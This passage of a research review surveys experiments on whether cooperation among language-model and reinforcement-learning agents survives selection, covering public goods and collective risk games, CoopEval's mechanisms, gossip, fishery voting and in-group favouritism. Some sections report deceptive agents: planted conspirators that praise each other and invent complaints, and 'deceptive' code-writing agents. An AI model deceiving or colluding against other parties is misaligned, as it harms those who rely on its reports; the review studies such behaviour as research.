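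GPT's typical selfish strategy instead starts by defecting and waits for others to cooperate. After two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half of the others cooperate, it defects until the end. Four copies of it playing together will therefore never contribute.

Willis and colleagues also varied the strength of selection. Stronger selection should have made the collective attitude more common if the success of cooperative groups gave it an overall advantage. These are the results for groups of four.

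| Selection strength β | Public goods: collective users / welfare | Collective risk: collective users / welfare | Common resource: collective users / welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53% / 71% | 26% / 67% | 61% / 83% |
| 1 | 40% / 65% | 18% / 57% | 56% / 91% |
| 4 | 18% / 49% | 24% / 56% | 12% / 94% |

In the public goods game, the collective attitude became less common as selection became stronger. Group selection may have slowed its decline, but it didn't outweigh the advantage of selfish agents. In the common resource game, collective users almost disappeared under the strongest selection, and 87% of users had Gemini's selfish strategies. Yet welfare rose to 94%, about what a group earns if all its members show restraint in every round.

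Willis and colleagues also varied how many games each agent played per generation. They had chosen four because an agent that plays few games may happen to meet only cooperators, and they expected group selection to act on such differences. Playing more games evens out this luck, but raising the number to 16 barely changed the share of collective users in groups of four. It stayed at 40% in the public goods game, rose from 18% to 19% in the collective risk game and fell from 56% to 54% in the common resource game. Such luck therefore seems to matter little compared with an agent's average payoff, which already includes its chances of meeting cooperators.

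### Why restraint can pay in a small group

Groups of four succeeded most clearly in the common resource game. The game's rules provide a simpler explanation for this success, because an agent that overharvests in a small group reduces its own future income.

Suppose three agents always show restraint. Over 20 rounds, a fourth agent collects 2.9 times the initial stock if it always harvests intensively and 2.5 times if it shows restraint, so overharvesting increases its payoff by only 15%. Now suppose that one of the other three already harvests intensively. If the fourth agent does too, the stock dwindles towards zero and the agent collects 0.8 times the initial stock, compared with 1.4 times if it shows restraint. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should then show restraint.

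In a group of 64, one agent's restraint barely changes the stock, so an agent nearly always gains by taking double. This matches the result for Claude's and GPT's users in groups of four, where the collective attitude was several times as common as the selfish one. Their selfish strategies, unlike their collective ones, were likely to ruin the stock they depended on.

The label "collective" is also least reliable in this game. When the prompt used the word "collective", all three models wrote strategies closer to the selfish set than to the ones they wrote for the other three synonyms. For Claude and Gemini, strategies written for different attitudes also behaved more alike than in the other games. The nearly even split between collective and selfish Gemini users, 43% to 41%, may mean that it made little difference which of the two strategies a user had.

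Being small helps a group less in the collective risk game. A contribution benefits the contributor only if the group would miss the threshold without it, which in a group of four happens when exactly one of the other three contributes. If players contribute at random and independently, the chance of this is at most 44%. A contribution costs 1 unit and brings the contributor 2 when it is decisive, so the contributor loses at least 0.11 units on average. In a group of 64, the chance is at most about 10% and the average loss is at least 0.8 units. Collective strategies made matters worse by contributing too often. When a group has more contributions than it needs, an agent can defect without endangering anyone's reward, so selfish agents did especially well in such groups.

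### When whole groups compete

The users in Willis and colleagues' simulation imitate individuals from anywhere in the population, and groups dissolve after each game, so no group ever replaces another. Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues (2026) studied selection at the group level in *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents*. According to *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), the prompts in Celiktemel and colleagues' experiment collapsed into defection when they evolved under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection.

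The Price equation predicts this difference. Individual selection compares agents across the whole population, so both parts of the equation count. If selection compares only group totals, the advantage defectors have inside each group drops out, leaving the positive part, (k − 1)/n. Cooperation then spreads at any group size. The shared reward networks in Cleanup and Harvest benefited from the same effect because the program selected them on the whole group's return.

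Group size still matters, though. With k = 2, the positive part is 0.25 in groups of four and 0.016 in groups of 64, because large random groups all contain roughly the same mix of agents, so selection has little variation to act on. In a population that is half cooperators, the share of cooperators in a typical group differs from the average by 25 percentage points in groups of four and by about 6 in groups of 64. The differences between large groups would grow only if the groups stayed together or recruited members similar to those they already had.

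Agents could also consider group success themselves when choosing whom to imitate. *When groups attract* (2026) models populations in which agents imitate others based on individual success, group success or both. The researchers also asked models from six families, including Claude, Gemini and GPT, which rule they preferred. The rule that combined both scored highest, though it won only slightly more of its pairwise comparisons than the alternatives. Giving the models a group-oriented identity also made them more inclined to contribute. If users or agents followed the combined rule, defectors in failing groups would attract fewer imitators than they do in Willis and colleagues' simulation. However, the models' stated preferences are weak evidence of how they would act in the game.

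### Contributions that protect nothing

Huynh and colleagues found a wide gap between answers and actions in another collective risk game. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, then sees what the others gave. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe destroys all the players' savings with probability p. Otherwise, they keep what they haven't contributed.

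An equal split of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round, which the researchers call the fair share. If the group reaches the target this way, each player keeps 20 units. If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep 40 × (1 − p) units. Reaching the target is best for the group when p exceeds one half. Contributing nothing is best when p is lower, including at p = 0, where there is no risk of loss to prevent.

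Five models each played this game with copies of themselves at eleven levels of risk, from 0 to 100%.

| Model | Units contributed per player at zero risk | Games that met the target, all risk levels | Average expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
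| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

The best possible average is 25.5 units. Gemini and Grok met the target every time, but Grok players kept contributing after the group had reached it. Each gave about 35 of its 40 units, 15 more than an equal split required. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups fell just short of the target.

All models except Grok gave about the fair share at every risk above zero. Human groups responded to the level of risk in the original experiment, which had the same rules. They met the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. A very cautious player might pay the fair share even at low risk to avoid losing everything, but neither caution nor concern for the group can explain paying at zero risk, when the others gain nothing from the contribution.

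The prompt accounts for part of this behaviour. It included a statement that the group "must" reach the target and two hints at an equal split. Removing the hints or the moral language left most contributions in place. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own cash payoff mattered, Claude's zero-risk contribution fell to 0.3 units and Gemini's to 1.4. Both still gave the fair share at 10% risk. With this addition, only GPT adjusted its contribution to the level of risk, giving 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%.

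In separate calls during a rerun with the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified which of the two plans would earn more and changed their answer when the risk changed, but their contributions stayed nearly the same.

### The lowest contributor at the table

Always contributing exactly the fair share works well among copies of the same model, but it leaves no margin if anyone contributes less. Groups of six Gemini players never missed the target. When one Qwen player replaced a Gemini player, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. When the pool was one round of fair shares short of the target before the final round, Qwen contributed nothing 92% of the time and Gemini 0.1% of the time. Claude's groups could still reach the target with a Qwen player because they contributed slightly more than necessary.

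Two players in the same game share the same pool and the same risk of disaster. Unless missing the target makes disaster certain, the player who contributed less therefore always has the higher expected payoff, even if its low contribution caused the group to miss the target.

Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from these mixed games to calculate which model would spread by Fermi imitation. In a population of six, where all agents play at one table, selection favours Qwen, which contributes least relative to its tablemates. At 90% risk, groups chosen by this process meet the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the model is chosen uniformly at random. In a population of 30, where agents play at randomly formed tables of six, selection favours Gemini at both 50% and 90% risk. The switch from Qwen to Gemini already occurs with seven or eight agents.

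A simplified calculation shows how one or two extra agents can reverse the result. Suppose there is only one Qwen agent, which always skips the last round and keeps 22 units, while every Gemini agent contributes its fair share and keeps 20. Any group that includes the Qwen agent then misses the target by 2 units. These are the expected payoffs.

| Risk | Qwen agent | Average Gemini agent, population of 6 | Average Gemini agent, population of 7 | Average Gemini agent, population of 30 |
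|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.8 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 50% | 11.0 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 18.3 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 16.9 |

With six agents, every Gemini agent is in Qwen's group and suffers from its shortfall, so Qwen comes out ahead at all three levels of risk. With seven, a Gemini agent avoids Qwen one time in six and then keeps its full 20 units, which is enough for Gemini to overtake Qwen at 50% and 90% risk. At 10% risk, missing the target lowers expected payoffs so little that Qwen stays ahead even among 30 agents. Qwen also comes out ahead at low risk in both populations in Huynh and colleagues' full calculation.

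The table covers only the arrival of the first Qwen agent and exaggerates the damage, since real groups with one Qwen player sometimes succeeded. If Qwen is already common, most groups fail, and the rare Gemini agent does slightly worse than the Qwen agents around it. The full calculation covers every mix. Its winners didn't change with stronger selection or a larger population, but they did change under weak selection or when the researchers removed one of the five models, so the result depends on which models took part. The result is also based on ten games per condition, all with the original prompt.

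### Group size and population size

Larger groups hurt cooperation in Willis and colleagues' simulation, which increased the number of agents that play together from 4 to 64 while keeping the population at 512. Huynh and colleagues instead kept the group at six and increased the competing population from 6 to 30, which helped cooperation in their calculation. The two results are compatible because one study varied group size and the other varied population size.

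One formula for the public goods game contains both sizes. Let n be the size of the group, N the size of the population and k the multiplier. If groups form at random and agents don't react to earlier rounds, a cooperator earns less than a defector by

1 − (k/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1)

A contributor gives up 1 unit and gets k/n back. The other group members also receive k/n each, so the return improves the contributor's position only relative to agents outside the group. The last fraction is the chance that a randomly chosen rival is outside the group. With k = 2, the formula gives the following values.

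| Group size | Population | Cooperator's disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 512 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 30 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 512 | 0.97 |

Each member's return on a contribution shrinks as the group grows, while a larger population has more outsiders who get none of it. Cooperators do best in small groups within a large population, and worst when the whole population plays in one group. They are always at a disadvantage in this game as long as k is smaller than n. Huynh and colleagues' game has a threshold, so a player who withholds a contribution can lose far more than they save, and a model that contributes its fair share can win outright once enough of its copies play in other groups.

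Neither study varied both sizes. The same logic applies to Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, where the small population of twelve added to the pressure towards stinginess.

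## Which rules and institutions keep cooperation going under selection?

In the large groups that Willis and colleagues simulated, no agent could tell who had defected, and selection removed most of the cooperation. Rules can help by tying an agent's payoff to whether it cooperates. *CoopEval* compares four rules: repeated play with the same partner, reputation, mediation and contracts. After selection, a mixed population of language models obtained at least 99% of the gains from full cooperation with repetition, mediation or contracts. Reputation worked much less well, and the researchers couldn't test it under selection.

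### Six models, four games

The population contained Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning enabled and one without. Each agent had instructions to maximize its own points. To discourage textbook answers, the prompts left out the names of the games and labeled the actions with codes such as A0 and A1.

Two of the games are familiar: a prisoner's dilemma in which giving up 1 point brings the partner 2, and a public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5. The other two are:

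- The traveler's dilemma. Two players each pick a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players earn that number. Otherwise both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who picked it and minus 2 for the other. Two players who pick 5 earn 5 each, but either could earn 6 by picking 4, and the same reasoning leads down to 2.
- The trust game. One player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Keeping the returns pays the second player more, so the first has no reason to invest.

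The table shows the average payoff of all six models, rescaled so that 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, simple record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
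| Reputation, nested record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated in about half of its decisions, but in a fifth in the public goods game.

### Meeting the same partner again

Under repetition, agents keep the same partners and see what everyone did in the last three rounds. After each round there is an 80% chance of another, so a game lasts five rounds on average. That is long enough for retaliation to deter defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, steady mutual cooperation earns an average of 10 points, while defecting against a partner who retaliates permanently earns 7.

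The models handled this well in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, where they had one partner, but less well in the public goods game, where retaliation also harms cooperators. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen made cooperation harder by often defecting in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma.

### Meeting a stranger with a record

The reputation mechanism assigns agents new random partners every round. With the simple record, an agent sees what its partner did in the last three rounds. The nested record also shows what the partner's earlier partners had done before meeting it, and so on back through earlier rounds.

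In theory, reputation can support full cooperation too. *CoopEval*'s proof relies on justified punishment, which agents can recognize only with the nested record. But the models cooperated less with the nested record than with the simple one. The extra information, or how the prompt presented it, apparently confused them more than it helped.

Average payoffs fell from 59% of the possible gain with fixed partners to 32% with changing ones. The researchers suggest that free riders can exploit others more easily when their partners keep changing, and that a few defectors can disrupt cooperation for everyone. A dispute between fixed partners concerns only the players involved, but when players rely on reputations, every later partner has to judge the dispute correctly.

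The agents' decisions and written reasoning fit this account. Under reputation, agents mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of their reasoning, far more than under any other mechanism, and never mentioned reciprocity. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. A good record brought little reward, as agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Some of this difference may reflect a general decline in cooperation as the game went on, since only first-round partners lack a record.

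In the prisoner's dilemma with simple records, the average payoff fell from 1.54 points to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. This directly contradicts the theory that a reputation is worth more when the game is likely to continue.

### Letting a mediator decide

A mediator is a third party that acts for the agents who delegate their decision to it. It plays the same action for all of them, chosen by how many have delegated, and follows a plan that everyone can read in advance. A good plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does.

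| | Partner delegates | Partner defects on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Agent delegates | 2 | 1 |
| Agent defects on its own | 1 | 1 |

Delegating to the mediator never leaves an agent worse off, because the mediator defects on its behalf when the partner doesn't delegate. An agent that refuses to delegate therefore can't exploit a partner that does.

The agents designed the mediators themselves. Each player proposed a plan, all players voted for any number of plans, and the plan with the most votes took effect. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposals made delegating the best reply to a partner who delegates. The figure was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games, mainly because GPT-4o and one other model in each game made weak proposals.

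A good plan helps only if agents use it, and GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to the winning mediator. In some cases GPT-4o worked out that delegating was its best option but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

### Putting a price on defection

A contract changes the payoffs directly by specifying how much a player pays to the others or collects from them for each action. The agents again propose contracts and vote, and the winning contract takes effect only if every player signs it.

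Suppose that anyone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma must give their partner 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 3 − 2 = 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2 instead of 0. An agent gets 2 points if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, whatever its partner does, so it does better by cooperating even if it doesn't trust its partner.

Before selection, contracts worked better than mediation, mainly because of their results in the public goods game. In that game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection for a player, whatever the others did. Once the players had signed, the remaining decision was simple enough for the weaker models.

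The gains from contracts weren't always shared fairly. In the public goods game, where full cooperation pays each player 1.5 points and full defection pays 1, Claude averaged only 0.85 points under contracts while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude did worse than if everyone had defected, even though the group earned nearly the maximum. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's average comes from three runs that differed widely.

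### Selection among the models

*CoopEval* applied replicator dynamics after the games were over. The researchers had every possible combination of models play each game three times and recorded the average payoffs. They then imagined a large population in which each of the six models had an equal share. At each of 1,000 steps, the program calculated what every model would earn against the current mix and updated the shares:

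new share ∝ old share × exp(0.1 × payoff)

A model that earns 1 point more than a rival grows by about 10.5% relative to it per step. This is like users gradually switching to whichever model has served them better.

Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o because the other models exploited its cooperation. Adding a mechanism made selection favor cooperation. Under mediation, GPT-4o earned only 24% of the possible gain because it often didn't delegate to the mediator, which would have protected it. As its share of the population shrank, the remaining models met more partners that delegated, and the average rose to 100% of the possible gain.

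The agents played no new games during these 1,000 steps and did not change their behaviour. The increase comes entirely from reweighting the same recorded games, so it shows that the models that cooperated well with each other also earned the most. Selection could change each model's share of the population but could not produce new strategies, and the simulation did not introduce mutants to test the final population.

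The starting mix of agents may matter as well. *CoopEval* proves that full cooperation can be stable under every mechanism if agents play well, but universal defection stays stable too. In the test, at least four of the six models could use mediators and contracts competently from the start. The researchers didn't try a population of mostly weaker models.

Small errors in the payoffs can also change which model survives. Over 1,000 steps, a steady lead of 0.05 points multiplies a model's share relative to a rival's by almost 150. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard errors of the models' average payoffs were between 0.02 and 0.07 points. The rise in cooperation is much larger than these errors, but it is less certain which model wins.

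A model's early payoff ranking can be a poor guide to how it fares under selection. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff when all models were equally common. By the end it had the second-lowest, and selection had nearly eliminated it, along with GPT-4o and the reasoning version of Gemini. Only the mix of partners had changed, so Qwen's early success must have come from groups that contained these declining models, including copies of itself. When grouped with the surviving models, it earned less than they did.

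The researchers chose this run as an illustration. Averaged over all three runs of the same game, Qwen fell much less, from first place at the start to third at the end.

### Gossip

In *CoopEval*, the program tells agents about a partner's past, whereas in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* the agents tell each other. They play a donation game in which only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did. The recipient then sends a public message about the donor in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Future donors can read all earlier messages before deciding whether to give.

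A donation costs 1 unit and brings the recipient 5. Agents alternate between the two roles and never meet the same partner twice. They value each round slightly less than the one before, by a discount factor γ. If everyone donates to agents with a good name, a donor gives up 1 unit now and receives 5 in the next round, which are worth 5γ today. Donating therefore pays if

γ ≥ c/b = 1/5

provided that recipients report truthfully and donors act on the reports. If nobody pays attention to gossip, universal defection is stable at any γ.

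With γ = 0.99 and no announced end, gossip increased the share of donors who gave for all eight models tested.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

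Some models also donated less when the future counted for less. The reasoning version of DeepSeek donated 100% of the time at γ = 0.99, 80% at 0.5 and never at 0.1, which is below the threshold of one fifth. GPT-4o Mini almost always donated at all three values. Its donations seem to reflect a fixed tendency more than a calculation of payoffs, and a rival that never donates could exploit it wherever donating doesn't benefit the donor.

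The figures are much higher than those for reputation in *CoopEval*, but the game's payoffs also favor cooperation more. With b five times c, the rule qb > c requires agents to know a partner's reputation more than 20% of the time. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, where b is twice c, they must know it more than 50% of the time. Comparing results with and without gossip is more reliable, because the agents and the payoffs stayed the same.

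Free riders can also misuse gossip. When a donor refuses to help a known free rider, the free rider is the one who describes what happened, and it has an incentive to leave out its own record. A stronger test of this problem added two agents that always defected, praised each other and invented complaints about the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the two conspirators, because they compared the messages with their own experience and gradually stopped donating to the conspirators.

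Cooperation also depended on the wording of the messages. It dropped sharply when the researchers replaced them with a bare 0 or 1, unless the agents knew in advance which number was good. Even then, several models cooperated less than they did with full sentences.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* covers a single generation. No agent is copied or replaced, so its results don't show whether agents that gossip honestly would outcompete those that gossip dishonestly or ignore what they read.

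### Punishment and copying

Agents can gossip without giving up resources, whereas in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game they had to spend resources to punish, and Gemini's agents destroyed much of their wealth that way. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya et al., 2025) studied punishment in the diner's dilemma, in which a group splits a restaurant bill equally and each member is tempted to order the expensive dish. The researchers gave language model agents strategies from an older mathematical model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson and let agents adopt each other's strategies by pairwise imitation. Explicit punishment reinforced cooperation, as the older model predicts. The experiment includes selection, but the researchers wrote the punishing strategies in advance.

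*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) combines punishment with copying and voting. Ten villagers fish in a lake that holds up to 300 fish. In every round, each villager chooses how hard to fish, eats a fixed amount and may fine another villager. Villagers whose balance falls below zero starve. The fish stock regrows fastest when the lake is half full, by 15 fish per round in the harsh environment and 45 in the rich one.

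The researchers first built a version with simple rule-based agents that imitated each other by the Fermi rule, so this version includes selection. When the program switched off punishment after 15 rounds, cooperation collapsed faster and the fish ran out sooner. In the published settings, however, punishing did not reduce an agent's payoff, so punishers had no disadvantage compared with villagers who left punishment to others.

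In the language model version, agents read about other villagers' effort and balances and may change their own approach within one generation, but nothing is copied from one agent to another. They don't see a table of payoffs, so they have to find out for themselves how fast the lake recovers.

### Starving beside a full lake

Gupta and colleagues started some villagers with an altruistic principle, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and others with a selfish one, such as "Compete to harvest more than others". In the harsh environment, altruistic groups running on the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer than selfish groups. Smaller models exhausted the lake early with either principle.

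In the rich environment, altruistic villagers running on smaller models sometimes caught so little that they starved while fish were still plentiful, and selfish groups often lasted longer. The rule-based version shows the same reversal. Gupta and colleagues think the language models stayed close to their first principle because they couldn't copy a better strategy outright.

These short lifetimes partly reflect how the researchers measured survival. They ended a run as soon as one villager starved, so a single villager that took too little counted as the collapse of the whole group. A group could therefore fail through too much restraint as well as too little, which simple measures of cooperation would miss.

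The starting principle mattered less than the model. In the rich environment, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time and the share of altruists for 2%. DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit. They agreed to cut fishing effort from the maximum to 60% within ten rounds, and later raised it slightly while arranging support for the poorest villagers. Groups running on Claude or GPT-4o usually lasted about 30 rounds.

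### Voting without imitation

After each round, every villager also proposed a policy for the community in its own words, and all the villagers voted on the proposals. The winning text appeared in everyone's instructions for the next round. The villagers themselves judged whether a neighbour had broken the policy.

Gupta and colleagues then removed voting, information about successful neighbours, or both, using three of the models. These are the average survival times. They don't report the full version's average, but it can be calculated from their other averages if all versions had the same number of runs.

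| Version | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16 |
| Learning from successful neighbours only | 18 |
| Voting only | 27 |
| Both | about 23 |

Voting helped a lot. Learning from successful neighbours hardly helped, and adding it to voting seems to have made groups collapse sooner. Voting alone worked best in groups that started out selfish, which survived for 38 rounds on average.

A villager that overfishes has the best balance for a while, so under payoff-biased imitation its neighbours learn to overfish. The damage to the lake appears later and affects everyone. A vote lets agents commit to a limit before they know who will profit from breaking it. The effect also depended on the model. With voting only, GPT-4o's groups survived for 17 rounds and those of the other two models for 32.

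### Programs that read each other

Agents could also reveal their intentions by letting opponents read their code before the game. A program might cooperate only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. If both players submit this program, neither can gain by switching to another, because any change to the code makes the opponent defect. Game theorists call such a pair a program equilibrium.

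This requires agents that understand code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner showed language models the code for 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string.

They then used replicator dynamics to compare their honest and deceptive Kimi K2 agents with a third type, told only to maximize its payoff. As in *CoopEval*, they calculated each type's share of the population from a fixed table of average payoffs, so the agents wrote no new programs as the population changed.

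In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the honest and deceptive types were both stable, and either could take over if it was common enough at the start. The plain payoff maximizers could not stay dominant. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that honest agents did well because tit-for-tat and similar strategies are easy to write and hard to exploit.

In the Coin Game, by contrast, the plain payoff maximizers took over from every starting mix. Two players move around a grid and collect coins of two colours. A player earns 1 point for a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one, so cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone. A fair rule for moving around a grid is harder to write as a short program than tit-for-tat.

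It isn't clear how much the visible code contributed to cooperation, because the published comparison has no version with hidden code. Each pair of agents met ten times and could rewrite their programs between meetings. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first meeting and much less afterwards, when agents adapted to what had happened earlier instead. Ordinary reciprocity could therefore explain much of the cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

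### Who enforces the rules

The agents had some say in most of these institutions, but the researchers' software did much of the work.

| Study and mechanism | Selection | Who made the rule | Who enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CoopEval*, repetition | Among models, on recorded payoffs | Researchers | Agents, by retaliating |
| *CoopEval*, reputation | None | Researchers, who also kept the records | Agents, by defecting |
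| *CoopEval*, mediation and contracts | Among models, on recorded payoffs | Agents, within a fixed format | Software |
| *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, gossip | None | Researchers built the channel, agents wrote the messages | Agents, by refusing to donate |
| Gupta and colleagues, language model fishery | None | Agents, by vote | Agents chose whom to fine, software collected |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, open code | Among types, on recorded payoffs | Researchers | Software, which ran exactly the code it had shown |

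Mediation and contracts gave the best results in *CoopEval*, but they are also the mechanisms the software enforced. No player could break a signed contract, bribe the mediator or refuse to pay, which removes the problem of second-order free riders. Repetition is more impressive because it reached 99% after selection even though the agents could rely only on each other's reactions.

Enforcement also took no points from the players. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation earns each player 1 point more than full defection. If running the contract took more than that 1 point from each player, they would be better off defecting without it. If it took less, the players would still have to settle who gives up the points, which brings back the second-order free riders, who benefit from enforcement without contributing to it.

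None of these experiments let selection act on the institutions themselves, whereas Yaman and colleagues did this with the sanctions among their reinforcement learning agents. An equivalent experiment with language models would give groups different contracts or voting rules, charge the groups for enforcement, and let agents leave for groups that do better.

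## Whom does the cooperation include?

The cooperation rate is an average over the agents that played, so it can be high even when nobody accepts some of them as partners. It also doesn't count the kinds of agent that the researchers never put into the population, or people outside the game who are harmed by what the agents do for each other.

### Choosing partners

In Wang and colleagues' assortative set-up, the program grouped the cooperators together. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), the agents chose their own partners. Twenty Q-learning agents played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In every round, each agent saw what all the others had done in their last game and picked one to play with, and the chosen agent couldn't refuse. Agents learned only from their own payoffs, and none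 reproduced.

At first the agents all learned to defect, because they couldn't yet tell good partners from bad ones. After about 2,500 episodes they had become better at finding recent cooperators, and exploited them. Exploitation began to fall around episode 5,000, as more agents defected against known defectors. By episode 10,000, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their last game. In comparison runs where agents were paired at random, they learned to defect and kept defecting.

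Most agents ended up playing something close to tit-for-tat. Among such agents, a cooperator plays the game it starts and, on average, about one more that another agent starts, earning roughly 6 points per round. A lone defector plays only the game it starts, because other agents don't choose it as a partner, and earns 1 point, because its partner retaliates. Exclusion halves its score, since with random partners it would play about two games and earn 2 points.

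Exclusion also hurt agents that punished defectors. As with image scoring, an agent that had just retaliated looked like a defector, so it was less likely to attract partners in the next round. While cooperation was still spreading, agents that always cooperated earned the most, since they left the punishing to others and kept a clean record. One advantage of recording only the last game is that a defector can become acceptable again by cooperating once.

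An agent can also be excluded from cooperation without having done anything to deserve it. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) trained agents that shared rewards in random groups. The groups changed every episode, and each agent received only a noisy signal of who shared with whom, so it had to judge the others by their behaviour. Baker then tested the agents without reward sharing.

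In one test, each of five agents chooses another agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. An agent whose choice isn't returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gains 1. Agents trained without shared rewards formed no teams and averaged 0. Baker's agents formed pairs that often lasted the whole episode. But five agents can form only two pairs, and while both pairs hold, the fifth agent's best option is to sit out.

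In the other, harsher test, Oasis, three agents need food to stay alive, there is enough for two, and they can attack each other. Agents trained without shared rewards died often, and the deaths were spread fairly evenly. Baker's agents died less and earned more on average, but up to 90% of the deaths in an episode fell on one agent, because the other two had teamed up to keep it from the food. The average reward doesn't show whether the excluded agent was worse off than before. If its share of deaths rose from a third to 90%, it died more often unless total deaths fell by more than 63%.

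### Labels, names and teams

Language model agents may also sort each other by group. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) divided eight agents into two teams with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent split ten points between a member of its own team and a member of the other. Chen then gave the agents single decisions that differed in one respect, such as whether the agents saw the team labels or the history of the ten rounds. In some decisions, agents could keep points for themselves instead of giving them away.

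The table shows favouritism, measured as points given to the agent's own team minus points given to the other team. For the last two columns, Chen replaced the real history with an invented one.

| Model | Label only, giving is free | Label only, giving is costly | Added by real history, giving is costly | Invented history: teams favour themselves | Invented history: own team favours the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
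| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 6.0 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.6 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 | −5.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

A label alone strongly affected most models only when giving was free. When giving was costly, the behaviour agents had seen from their team mattered more, and they extended that behaviour to strangers with the same label. When the invented history showed everyone splitting evenly, favouritism almost disappeared. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they observe and have no fixed preference for their own side.

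Favouritism can spread from one agent to another. Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies during live play, but strongly favoured its own team after reading that others had done so. Astra agents might therefore stay even-handed among themselves but pick up favouritism from other models in a mixed population. Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other team but hardly copied favouritism.

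History also made agents more generous. Without it, they kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model, while most models kept less than 3 with it. Many of the newer models gave only to their own team, but a measure that counted only the points given away would still show a rise in cooperation.

Team labels can also protect free riders. When a teammate had been stingy and an outsider generous, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, but the four smallest still favoured the teammate. Under selection, a free rider with the right label could exploit agents like these four. The size of these effects depends on the prompt, and in some of the smaller models a plainer wording removed the effect of past behaviour.

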